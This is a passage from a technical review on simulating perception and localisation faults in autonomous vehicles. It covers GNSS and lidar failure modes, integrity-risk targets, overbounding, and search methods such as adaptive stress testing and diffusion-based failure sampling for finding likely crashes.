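The software first records a run without faults. For every frame, it considers 41 possible faults, such as an obstacle disappearing or the throttle opening fully. A Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the system's variables depend on one another, predicts the car's motion one step after each fault. The software calculates the margin δ from that prediction and runs a full simulation only if no margin remains.

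In three urban scenarios with Apollo, the method selected 561 faults in less than four hours. Simulating them took another 54 hours, and 460 (82%) led to a hazard, meaning the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 frames. In one of these frames, a pedestrian had just appeared in the world model and the fault removed them.

By comparison, 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards. This exaggerates the Bayesian method's advantage, because nearly half of the random injections were tiny hardware faults in a different driving system, made by NVIDIA, and most of these faults never affected its driving commands. The three Apollo scenarios contain 295,200 possible single faults. If the 460 hazards were the only ones, random draws from that list would find one in about 640 attempts, and the Bayesian method's yield would still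 be about 500 times higher.

The paper's claimed 3,690-fold speed-up compares the 615 days needed to simulate every fault in one scenario with only the four hours of selection. Including the 54 hours of simulation reduces the speed-up to about 250-fold.

Many of the dangerous faults were outside perception. The most common targets were the throttle command (24%) and the controller input (18%), followed by the obstacle type reported by the combined sensors (15%). The method is also poorly suited to errors that build up slowly, such as a drifting position estimate, because it looks only one step ahead.

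### The gap in the fitted models

Injecting errors can show which ones are dangerous, but estimating how often they occur requires a model fitted to data, and ordinary logs contain few examples of severe degradation. The nuScenes scenes total about 5.6 hours. If dense fog made up 0.1% of that time, the dataset would contain 20 seconds of it, or about 40 labelled moments spread over hundreds of combinations of position and visibility. Smoothing would fill in the combinations that have no data with estimates based mostly on clear weather.

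More data would not help if the model left out the cause of the errors. In the earlier low-sun example, the detector misses 1% of frames in ordinary light and 90% in glare, and glare affects one approach in 10,000. Suppose an engineer fits a single two-state chain, with no variable for glare, to an unlimited log of such approaches. In the fitted chain, a miss is followed by another miss only 1.8% of the time, because most misses in the log happen in ordinary light. The table compares this model with one that treats glare separately.

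| Model | Chance of a one-second miss (20 frames) |
|---|---|
| True value | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One chain, no variable for glare | about 10⁻³⁵ |
| Separate model for glare, miss rate estimated at 80% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Separate model for glare, miss rate estimated at 95% | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

The single chain matches the detector's average miss rate exactly but implies that a one-second miss will never happen. It would also look accurate on most held-out data, because those data contain equally little glare. Treating glare separately brings the estimate much closer to the true value, but a modest error in the miss rate still changes the estimate by a factor of three to ten. A real log would contain few approaches in glare from which to measure that rate.

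### Ways to fill the gap

The most direct remedy is to include the weather in the model. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* proposes a term for conditions such as light and fog density, or separate models for day and night. Its experiments don't use this term, and the model Piazzoni and colleagues later fitted to nuScenes also leaves out weather. The simulations by Vassilev and colleagues suggest starting with fog density and the height of the sun. Including these conditions would still require enough data for each one.

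Engineers can avoid the need for such data by specifying the errors instead of fitting them. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models errors as random jumps, measurement noise and a bias that stays within a fixed limit. An engineer can then check whether the car stays safe throughout that range. This does not show how often failures happen, and the result depends on the chosen limits. *Mind the Noise* (2026), which tests software that predicts other vehicles' movements, sets the standard deviation of position errors at 0.001 times the distance. That is four centimetres at 40 metres, where dense fog might hide a dark car completely. The paper models missed detections separately, with a probability that depends on distance.

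Another option is to degrade recordings deliberately and fit the model to the results. *Worsening Perception* (2021) describes software that adds weather effects to real or simulated camera images. It aims to reduce detection performance as real bad weather does, more than to reproduce the weather's exact appearance. If a team applied such effects to all of nuScenes, it would have 5.6 hours of labelled driving at each level of fog, instead of perhaps 20 seconds.

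This brings back the problem of simulating sensors accurately. If the artificial fog hides cars at 50 metres and real fog hides them at 26, the fitted model will have the same error. But the team can check the artificial fog before running any driving simulations, by comparing how the miss rate rises with distance in real and artificial fog of the same density. This check needs far less data from real fog than fitting thousands of parameters would.

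## Simulating lost and misleading position estimates

A simulator tracks the car's true position, so it can imitate a localisation failure by giving the planner a position that is wrong by a chosen amount. Choosing errors that resemble real ones is harder. Real position errors often last for seconds or minutes, recur at the same places, and go undetected by the car.

### How a car loses its position

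Satellite positioning can drop out, or it can give a wrong position with no obvious sign of failure. Tunnels block the signals. Among tall buildings, some signals reach the car only after bouncing off a wall, and the longer path shifts the calculated position. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GLIO2*, warn that a single bad measurement can add an error of tens of metres. Deliberate interference can cause either problem: jammers drown out the signals, while counterfeit signals ("spoofing") shift the estimate. Reid, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Satellite Navigation For The Age of Autonomy*, cite more than 50,000 disruptions in Europe between 2016 and 2018, and put the cost of a spoofing attack at as little as $100.

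Joubert, Reid and Noble (2020), in *Developments in Modern GNSS and Its Impact on Autonomous Vehicle Architectures*, say that gaps in reception usually last a few seconds. But in the largest survey they list for precise positioning, which covered 30,000 km of mostly highway driving in 2018, half of the gaps in the most precise type of fix lasted more than ten seconds, and a fifth lasted more than 40.

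Inertial drift can build up quickly during a gap. If an accelerometer is off by a constant amount b, the position error after t seconds is

½bt²

If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the error is half a metre after 10 seconds and 8 metres after 40. Wheel-speed sensors and lidar slow this growth, but their estimates drift too.

Lidar localisation finds the position where the current scan best fits a stored map or earlier scans. On a long bridge or in a tunnel, the scan fits almost equally well at many points along the road. Zhang and colleagues drove a car across a 5.66 km sea bridge at up to 96 km/h, and every other lidar-based system they tested lost its position completely. Their system, which combines lidar with raw satellite measurements, had a horizontal error of 1.6 metres.

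Lidar matching can also fail because the road has changed. *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a Baidu system tested partly in a district where workers had repaved a road after the mapping drive. A version that matched only how brightly surfaces reflected the laser was within 0.3 metres of the true position 93% of the time, but its worst error was almost 12 metres. When the team also matched the height of the surroundings and adjusted the weight given to each, the worst error fell to 0.32 metres.

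The most dangerous failure is a match to the wrong place that the software treats as reliable. Zhang and colleagues explain how this can happen in traffic. Moving vehicles bias the lidar match, and the software underestimates the match's uncertainty, so it gives the match more weight than the satellite data that could have corrected it.

Suppose the lidar match is one metre off, but the software gives it a standard deviation of 0.05 metres. The satellite fix is correct, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The usual method weights each source by the inverse of its variance, so the lidar gets 100 times the weight of the satellite fix. The combined estimate is 0.99 metres off, with a stated standard deviation of just under 0.05 metres. A check that compares the two sources might not help, because a one-metre gap is about two standard deviations, and a gap at least that large would occur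 by chance about 5% of the time.

### Detected outages and undetected errors

A car that detects that it has lost its position can slow down or stop. Joubert and colleagues say that localisation failures in driverless designs often trigger an emergency stop. Stopping in a tunnel can be dangerous too, but the planner is at least responding to the problem. If the error goes undetected, the planner steers normally along the wrong path.

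Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019) adapt aviation's terms for this distinction in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*. The true error is unknown during driving, so the car continually calculates a protection level, an upper bound on its current error, and compares it with the alert limit (the largest safe error). If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, localisation is unavailable and the car should not rely on it. Integrity risk is the probability, usually per hour, that the true error exceeds the alert limit while the protection level is below it.

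The table shows some possible cases with an alert limit of 0.29 metres.

| True error | Protection level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0.25 m | Normal driving |
| 0.10 m | 0.50 m | The car slows or stops, although its position was good enough |
| 0.80 m | 1.20 m | The car slows or stops, and needed to |
| 0.27 m | 0.20 m | The bound is wrong, but the car is still in its lane |
| 0.80 m | 0.25 m | The car may leave its lane without warning |

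Only the last case counts towards integrity risk. A developer can reduce that risk by making the protection level more cautious, but the car will then make more unnecessary stops.

The alert limit depends on the size of the car and the road. A car 2.1 metres wide in a straight 3.6-metre freeway lane has 0.75 metres of room on each side. After allowing for bends and errors in heading, Reid and colleagues calculate a lateral limit of 0.57 metres. Local streets have narrower lanes and tighter corners, so the limit falls to 0.29 metres, with a heading error of no more than half a degree. These figures are for the largest passenger vehicles, and a mid-size car has about 0.15 metres more room on a local street.

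Errors in the map use up some of this margin. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) splits the allowed error equally between the map and the position estimate, which leaves the estimate 0.21 metres on local streets. Research systems can exceed this limit in cities. The method in *GNSS/Multi-Sensor Fusion Using Continuous-Time Factor Graph Optimization for Robust Localization* (2023) worked in dense urban areas where a standard one failed, but its average error on a 17 km route through Aachen was 0.48 metres.

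### A target of one failure in 100 million hours

Reid and colleagues set the acceptable integrity risk at about 10⁻⁸ per hour. They work backwards from a goal for road deaths:

1. US commercial aviation averaged 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per vehicle mile between 2010 and 2015. They adopt this rate as the goal for self-driving cars.
2. Dividing by 1.09 deaths per fatal crash and rounding down gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile.
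3. They assume that one failure in 100 causes a fatal crash, which allows 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile.
4. They divide this equally between the vehicle's mechanical and electrical systems and the driving software and sensors, giving each 10⁻⁸.
5. They allot a tenth of the driving system's share, 10⁻⁹ per mile, to localisation.
6. At speeds of 10 to 85 mph, this comes to between 1 × 10⁻⁸ and 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. They use the strict end of the range.

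They call the goal a hundredfold improvement in road safety, but their own figures give about 47-fold, since the US road death rate in 2016 was 1.18 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

The third step is the least certain because it applies the fatality rate of police-reported crashes, about one in 172, to localisation failures. Many of these failures would be harmless drifts on an empty road, which would make the target stricter than necessary, but a drift into oncoming traffic is far deadlier than a typical collision. The shares in steps four and five are design choices. The result is an order-of-magnitude estimate, though it matches the 10 failures per billion hours that Reid and colleagues give for the strictest level of ISO 26262. For partly automated cars, *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* proposes a looser target of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

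Test driving alone cannot confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. The 3/n bound would require 300 million hours without a failure, or 9 billion miles at 30 mph. The car would also need an independent record of its true position throughout.

### How an accurate system can hide a dangerous tail

Engineers therefore tend to measure ordinary errors and extrapolate. Reid and colleagues ask for errors below 0.10 metres 95% of the time on local streets. They derive this figure by assuming errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), although they note that real errors may not. A Gaussian error exceeds 5.73 standard deviations with probability 10⁻⁸. Dividing the 0.29-metre limit by 5.73 gives a standard deviation of about 0.05 metres, so 95% of errors are below 0.10 metres.

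With a standard deviation of exactly 0.05 metres, the chance of exceeding the limit is

P(|error| > 0.29) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁹

Now suppose that in one moment in 10,000, perhaps beside a particular glass building, the standard deviation rises to 0.5 metres. An error in such a moment has a 56% chance of exceeding the limit, so the overall chance becomes

0.9999 × 7 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.0001 × 0.56 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵

This is more than 8,000 times the Gaussian figure, yet the overall standard deviation rises only from 5.00 to 5.02 centimetres, and the 95% accuracy hardly changes. Average performance does not reveal the problem, as was also true of the persistent perception errors in glare.

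Both figures are probabilities at a single moment, but the target is a rate per hour, so comparing them requires knowing how long errors last. If the bad moments come in ten-second spells, the car encounters one about every 28 hours. If the error also stays constant during each spell, the car exceeds the limit about once every 50 hours, which is two million times as often as the target allows for undetected failures. A ten-hour test drive would have a 70% chance of encountering none of these spells.

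Baidu's results contain a real example of such a tail. Reid, Chan and colleagues report that Baidu's localisation met the limits for city driving 99.99% of the time with lidar and inertial sensors, and 100% when satellite positioning was added. They also report 95% for lidar alone, but the original paper by Wan and colleagues gives no lidar-only results. The 95% belongs to an older method from other researchers, which Wan and colleagues ran for comparison and which also used satellite and inertial data.

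| Method | Within 0.3 m, regular roads (48.1 km) | Within 0.3 m, weak satellite reception (10.4 km) |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 82.25% | 95.02% |
| Baidu, lidar and inertial | 99.42% | 99.99% |
| Baidu, lidar, inertial and satellite | 99.54% | 100% |

On regular roads, the full Baidu system had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 5.4 centimetres. Its error was above 30 centimetres 0.46% of the time, or about one moment in 220. If its errors were Gaussian and similar in every direction, this would happen in fewer than one moment in a trillion.

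The score of 100% is also weaker evidence than it looks. At 30 km/h, 10.4 km takes about 20 minutes, and 20 minutes without a failure is compatible with a true rate of almost nine failures an hour. Wan and colleagues could not score another 2.1 km of the test drives, which went through tunnels, because they had no reliable reference position there.

### Overbounding

Aviation engineers guard against hidden tails in the error distribution with a practice called overbounding. They replace the measured distribution with a wider one, usually a Gaussian, chosen so that it never understates the chance of a large error. They then calculate the protection level from the wider distribution.

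In the example above, the true distribution produces errors beyond 1.95 metres with probability 10⁻⁸. A Gaussian that covers the tail down to that probability needs a standard deviation of 0.34 metres, almost seven times the measured value. Overbounding with this Gaussian would keep the system from understating its errors, but the protection level would be 1.95 metres at all times, so the car could never use its position estimate on a local street.

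The remedy is to recognise the bad moments and bound the position error in them separately. The protection level would then be about 0.29 metres most of the time, just within the limit, and 2.9 metres in the bad moments, when the car would slow down or stop. But to keep the total probability at 10⁻⁸, the software could overlook only about one bad moment in 16,000.

An overbound is also only as reliable as the data and assumptions behind it. An aircraft approaching a runway usually has a clear view of the sky, whereas a car's satellite errors can change from one street to the next. If the test drives never passed the glass building, an engineer could widen the measured distribution by half and still fail to cover the rare, large errors. Simulation can help by producing the missing conditions.

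### Degrading lidar scans in mapping systems

Felix, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sensor-Aware Phenomenological Framework for Lidar Degradation Simulation and SLAM Robustness Evaluation*, tested how worse lidar data affect position estimates. They altered recorded scans from three lidars at four levels of severity, then ran five systems that build a map and locate themselves in it at the same time. The alterations included deleting 15% to 40% of points, narrowing the field of view by 10 to 40 degrees, blocking patches of the scene and adding 1 to 5 centimetres of noise. The table shows the range of average position errors across the five systems.

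| Lidar | Two offices, light | Two offices, extreme | Outdoor road, light | Outdoor road, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livox Avia | 0.09–0.44 m | 0.41–7.0 m | 0.30–0.80 m | 0.48–4.2 m |
| Livox Mid-360 | 0.04–0.09 m | 0.04–0.09 m | 0.31–0.59 m | 0.43–1.8 m |
| Ouster OS0-128 | 0.06–0.09 m | 0.14–0.18 m | 0.45–0.84 m | 0.42–1.4 m |

The Avia's indoor results show why an engineer can't extrapolate from mild faults. In the first office, FASTER-LIO's average error rose from 0.19 to 0.30 metres over the first three severity levels, then jumped to 4.1 metres at the fourth. Felix and colleagues attribute the largest errors to systems failing to recover their position after losing it, rather than to gradual drift. The type of lidar mattered as much as the software. With the Mid-360, none of the five systems averaged more than 0.11 metres of error in either office, at any severity.

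The pattern is less consistent outdoors. With the Ouster, the average error of another system, FAST-LIO2, fell from 0.60 metres under light damage to 0.42 metres under extreme damage. More damage is unlikely to have improved the estimate, so differences of this size are probably weak evidence about robustness.

These results do not transfer directly to a robotaxi. The systems had neither a prepared map nor satellite positioning to correct their drift, and none averaged less than 0.29 metres of error on the outdoor road at any severity. The alterations also leave out the physics of fog and rain, so an "extreme" scan does not correspond to any particular weather.

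### Recreating a fault from a race

*Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting for an Autonomous Racing Stack* (Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, 2025) describes how a racing team at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia used simulation to study a fault from a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2024. The car's inertial measurements dropped out for 400 milliseconds as it entered a corner, and the position estimate from lidar and inertial data then veered off the track. The software detected the fault, rejected that estimate and stopped the car using a model of its motion.

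The team recreated the dropout to find out what would have happened if the car had kept going. This required a closed-loop simulation because the real recording ends with the car stopping. The simulated car stayed close to its true path for a while without the lidar-based estimate, then stopped when the variance of its position estimate passed the safety threshold of 0.03 square metres. If the lidar-based estimate had recovered before then, the car could have stayed in the race.

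The threshold corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17 centimetres. Under the Gaussian assumption, the 10⁻⁸ bound at this threshold would be about a metre, which may be acceptable on a wide circuit but not on a local street. The threshold also relies on the software's estimate of its uncertainty, so a match to the wrong place would not trigger it if the software estimated low uncertainty.

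The team injects faults by intercepting messages between parts of the software. It can delay a message, repeat an old value, or add a constant offset or random noise. In one test, the car approached a slower opponent at 270 km/h and lost its satellite and optical sensors as it began to overtake. When its inertial data and lidar-based estimate were delayed by 100 milliseconds, the car wobbled but completed the manoeuvre and stopped safely. When the team increased the delay in the lidar-based estimate to 500 milliseconds, the car hit its opponent and left the track. At 270 km/h, a car travels 7.5 metres in 100 milliseconds and 37.5 metres in 500.

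Lambertini and colleagues don't yet simulate lidar or camera data, so they can impose a late or wrong lidar-based position estimate but can't show which scenes would cause one. Their simulations are therefore good evidence of how the car responds to a given fault, but they don't measure how often that fault occurs.

### Position noise in end-to-end driving models

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) added position errors to neural networks that plan a path directly from sensor data. Their main aim was to test a method for adapting such networks while driving. The table shows how one network, UniAD, performed without adaptation on recorded scenes from nuScenes. Each noise level is the standard deviation of a Gaussian error centred on zero.

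| Position noise | Heading noise | Planned paths that hit something |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.29% |
| 0.2 m | 0.5° | 0.85% |
| 0.5 m | 1° | 1.22% |
| 1 m | 2° | 1.30% |
| 2 m | 5° | 1.75% |
| 4 m | 10° | 2.68% |

Even the lowest noise level nearly tripled the collision rate, but every noisy run also included motion blur in the camera images, so the increase can't be attributed to position errors alone. Another network, CoIRL-AD, was almost unaffected at the one-metre level, with a collision rate of 0.19% compared with 0.18% on clean data. The paper explains how the position noise reaches the other five networks but not how it reaches CoIRL-AD, so this result may not mean that CoIRL-AD tolerates position errors.

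Fang and colleagues draw a new error for each frame, which also makes the noise unlike most localisation failures. With one metre of noise, the apparent movement between two frames half a second apart is typically wrong by 1.4 metres, equivalent to a speed error of about 10 km/h. A real drift changes far less in half a second. A constant one-metre offset would cancel out in a network that uses only the change in position between frames, but it could put a car that relies on a stored map in the wrong part of its lane.

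The adaptation method compares the network's earlier plans with the car's measured motion, so it works less well when that measurement is poor. At the one-metre level, it cut UniAD's collision rate from 1.30% to 0.32%. At the four-metre level, the rate fell from 2.68% to 1.43%, but the planned paths were no closer to the human drivers' paths. The tests replayed recorded driving, so they can't show whether an early error would have led to a larger one.

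### Why a clean signal cut is a weak test

The easiest localisation fault to program is a complete loss of satellite signals for a fixed time. In *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor*, a student project at Florida Gulf Coast University, Merryman-Smith, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) cut the signal to a simulated tractor for 20 seconds. The software detected the loss after about two seconds and continued using its inertial and wheel sensors. The students call the final drift of 2.46 metres "bounded", but at 0.3 metres per second the tractor had travelled only about 6 metres during the outage.

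They acknowledge that real degradation is gradual and intermittent, and depends on how the surroundings reflect the signals. Cutting the signals abruptly reproduces none of this. It also gives the software an unmistakable sign of failure, so it mainly tests how the car handles an outage it has already detected.

Checks that would catch a sudden error can miss a gradual one. Suppose the software receives one satellite fix a second and rejects any that differs from its current estimate by more than 1.5 metres. It would reject a sudden jump of 3 metres. But if reflected signals shift the fix by a further 0.3 metres each second and the estimate follows closely, every fix passes the check, and after ten seconds the estimate is about 3 metres off. Intermittent reception can make this worse, because the estimate becomes less certain during each gap. The software may then accept a larger correction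 from the next fix, even if reflections have distorted it.

Tying position errors to location matters because cars follow the same streets repeatedly. If a simulator draws errors at random along a route, a period of large errors will usually fall on an easy stretch of road. On a real route, the tall buildings that reflect satellite signals may stand beside a busy junction, where the car can least tolerate a position error. A more realistic simulator could replay satellite measurements recorded on that street, or use a 3D model of the buildings to calculate which signals they would block or reflect at a given time. The errors would then grow and fade as the car moved, and return whenever it passed the same corner with the satellites in similar positions.

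Software that learns to detect localisation failures needs the same care. Simulation is convenient for training it because the simulator can label every moment with the true error. Felix and colleagues suggest monitoring the number of lidar points, the coverage of the field of view and the density of features, so that the car can switch to a fallback before its position estimate diverges. But a detector trained mostly on missing data may not learn to recognise failures in which the data looks complete. Near a reflective building, for example, the receiver may still report plenty of satellites, and on a repaved road the lidar returns a full scan that no longer matches the map. Developers can check for this weakness by leaving one type of failure, such as reflected signals, out of the training data and then measuring how often the detector misses it.

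## Searching for the disturbances most likely to cause a crash

A simulator can delete or misplace other vehicles in what the car perceives, or shift the car's estimate of its own position, but engineers have to choose which errors to try. Very few errors drawn at random from the disturbance model would make a good driving system crash, so search algorithms use the results of earlier runs to find errors that bring the car closer to a crash.

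Let x = (x₁, …, x_T) be a sequence of disturbances, one for each time step, and let p(x) be its probability density under the disturbance model. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks. Falsification looks for any x that makes the system fail. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing x with the highest p(x). The third task, estimating the overall failure probability, requires reweighting the failures. Some newer algorithms try to generate many failures in proportion to their probability:

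p(x | failure) ∝ p(x) if x causes a failure, and 0 otherwise

Falsification algorithms often search for the run with the worst safety margin. This tends to produce implausible failures, because an extreme enough disturbance can make almost any car crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment.

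The same happens with perception errors. In the earlier low-sun example, with the stopped vehicle 40 metres away and the camera recording 20 frames a second, missing six frames in a row is just enough to cause a crash, and missing 30 causes a crash at full speed. If the camera misses 1% of frames independently, six misses in a row have a probability of 10⁻¹² and 30 have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. A search for the most severe crash would still choose the 30-frame sequence. If glare raises the miss rate to 90%, that sequence is only about 12 times less likely than the six-frame one, so the disturbance model matters as much as the search.

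### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing trains a second piece of software, the adversary, to choose the disturbances. It uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Lee and colleagues used the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph (40 km/h). Each time step works as follows:

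1. The adversary receives the state, which is the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car.
2. It chooses an action, which sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian.
3. The simulator applies the action and the driving software responds. The adversary needs no knowledge of how that software works.
4. The adversary receives a reward.

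The adversary's policy is a neural network that converts states into actions. After each batch of runs, training adjusts the network to make actions with high rewards more likely. The reward has three cases.

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car crashes | Zero, or a bonus |
| The run ends without a crash | A large penalty, plus a further penalty that grows with the distance by which the car missed |
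| The run continues | log p(xₜ), the log-probability of the disturbance at that step |

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that crash, the most probable sequence earns the highest total reward. The near-miss penalty helps early in training, when the adversary has not yet caused a crash, because a run that misses by one metre earns more than one that misses by five.

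With Gaussian noise, an error of z standard deviations lowers the log-probability by z²/2. One error of four standard deviations lowers it by 8, while ten errors of one standard deviation lower it by 5 in total, so the ten small errors are about 20 (e³) times as likely. If either would cause a crash, the adversary should learn to make the ten small errors.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is also an upper bound on the probability of any other single failing sequence. They caution that the search can stop at a failure that is only more likely than similar ones, in which case the bound is wrong. Even a correct bound does not limit the total probability of failure across all sequences.

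A more practical problem in the crossing tests was that only one of the three set-ups produced a useful finding. In that one, the car hit a pedestrian who was walking almost normally, because it ignored people until they stepped into the road. In the other two, the pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues concluded that the collisions gave engineers no reason to change the car.

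One remedy is to change what counts as a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken rules for safe distances and braking from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. In most of the resulting collisions, the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one, it did not stop at all for a pedestrian because of sensor noise.

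### Stress testing lidar in simulated rain

In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) applied the method to perception. They added simulated rain to the lidar scans from 123 clear-weather nuScenes scenes, using software that removes points, shifts them and creates false returns. They then ran the altered scans through a standard object detector, a tracker and a network that predicts where other vehicles will go.

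A tracking failure meant losing a vehicle or misplacing it by more than two metres. A prediction failure meant that the network's five most confident predictions all ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position. The adversary looked for likely failures using tree search, which tries branching sequences of disturbances and returns to the promising ones.

The researchers compared the method with two baselines. Random search drew the same number of rain sequences and kept the most likely failure. The other baseline, Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), deletes the lidar points that matter most to the detector, regardless of how likely rain is to remove them.

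| Search | Scenes with a failure | Average number of observations before failure |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | 69.1% | 5.8 |
| Random, heavy rain (20–40 mm/h) | 25.1% | 12.2 |
| Stress testing, heavy rain | 51.2% | 7.5 |
| Random, lighter rain (5–15 mm/h) | 22.1% | 13.9 |
| Stress testing, lighter rain | 31.7% | 8.6 |

All of these were tracking failures. When the researchers looked only for prediction failures, stress testing found them in 29.3% of scenes and random search in 21.9%, while ISO found none. The failures that stress testing found were also generally more likely under the rain model. This may be partly because they were shorter, since each extra step usually lowers the total log-probability.

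A simpler test on one vehicle shows more clearly why probability matters. Each lidar point on the vehicle had a 10% chance of disappearing. Stress testing removed 15 points in a single scan, and the detector reported the vehicle facing almost the opposite way. ISO removed 112 points over several scans and hid the vehicle completely. A point is nine times more likely to stay than to disappear, so the 97 extra deletions make ISO's sequence about 9⁹⁷, or more than 10⁹², times less likely than the one stress testing found.

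The size of the rain disturbances is less clear. The paper reports that stress testing in heavy rain removed about 0.04% of the points on the affected vehicle, compared with 8.1% for ISO. On a vehicle with a few hundred points, 0.04% is less than one point. Either shifted and false points caused most of the failures, or the paper labelled a fraction as a percentage and the true figure is about 4%.

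The study also replayed recorded drives, so none of its failures is a crash. In one example, rain made a neighbouring car appear to turn into the test vehicle's lane. Delecki and colleagues suggest that this could cause needless hard braking, but testing that would require a closed-loop simulation.

### Mode collapse and diffusion-based failure sampling

An adversary that has found one reliable way to cause a crash gains little by searching for others, so its runs may all be variations on the same failure, a problem known as mode collapse. Corso and colleagues tried to counter this by rewarding the adversary for crashes that differed from earlier ones.

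Diffusion-based failure sampling instead tries to learn the whole distribution of failures. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by reversing a gradual noising process. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train it in a loop:

1. Draw disturbance sequences from p(x), simulate them and record how close each run came to failure.
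2. Train the diffusion model to generate sequences for a requested safety margin.
3. Request margins between the current threshold and failure, and simulate the results.
4. Lower the threshold so that only the least safe runs, such as the bottom 30%, fall below it.
5. Retrain on the least safe runs collected so far, and repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

The two methods were compared on a simulated lunar lander with noisy measurements of its position and tilt. Two billion ordinary runs, which took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core, gave a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ and a reference set of failures. Coverage is the share of those reference failures that have a generated failure close by.

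| Method | Runs that failed after training | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 67% | 88% |

Stress testing produced failures more often but missed nearly all the different ways the system could fail. Fixing only the failure it found could leave most of the others in place.

The advantage of diffusion sampling varies widely between problems. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025) tested a simulated car at a junction with another vehicle approaching from one of four directions. In the hardest case, 707 million ordinary runs produced 1,028 collisions, while 21% of the diffusion model's runs ended in a collision. In another case, only 0.48% of the diffusion model's runs did, about six times the ordinary rate. Coverage ranged from 43% to 90%.

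These comparisons with real failures matter because the training loop doesn't guarantee the right proportions. It draws only the first batch from p(x), then trains on the diffusion model's own output without correcting for how likely each sequence is. When a system fails too rarely for ordinary sampling to produce a reference set, nobody can check the coverage.

### A test on a commercial trucking planner

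Most of this research used simple driving models. But in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied both methods to the planner of Torc Robotics, a US self-driving truck company. Torc supported the work and employs three of the authors. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a motorway, and the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

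| | Ordinary sampling | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs ending in a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the errors | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Typical relative speed at impact | – | 46 km/h | 39 km/h |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |

The table leaves out the 1,000 training runs that each of the two search methods also used. Even so, diffusion sampling raised the planner's collision rate at least 20-fold. The planner never crashed in ordinary sampling, which by the 3/n rule means its collision rate under this noise could be as high as 0.15% per run. A standard academic driving model crashed in 40.1% of ordinary runs, so success at finding crashes in such models had been little evidence of how well a method would work on commercial ones.

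The errors from diffusion sampling were also far more probable. Their average log-probability was about 1,380 higher, a factor of roughly 10⁶⁰⁰ in probability density. Longer runs could account for some of the difference, since each total sums the log-probabilities of every step before the collision. But a gap this large suggests that stress testing, which is meant to find the most likely failure, did not come close to finding it.

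Warner and colleagues describe the likelihoods of the diffusion failures as similar to those of ordinary runs. As with the sequences that Sadeghi and colleagues found, this doesn't mean that such failures are common. If the noise is independent and centred on zero, a sequence of 20 errors, each one standard deviation to the left, has the same density as a sequence of 20 errors of the same size in mixed directions. But only about one in a million of the possible left-right sequences is all left.

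Nine of the 300 diffusion runs ended in a collision, and ten more came within 1.5 seconds of one. The researchers classified four of the collisions as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, its physical limit. They attributed the other five to the planner.

That division is less clear than it sounds. If a truck is closing on a vehicle directly ahead, the braking it needs is

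(closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the required braking is 5 metres per second squared with a gap of 10 metres, but 10 with a gap of 5 metres. A perception error that delays the truck's reaction can therefore make an avoidable collision "unavoidable". On average, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. The paper does not divide the collisions from stress testing into avoidable and unavoidable ones, so it is unclear how many of them the planner could have prevented.

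### Recurring patterns of error

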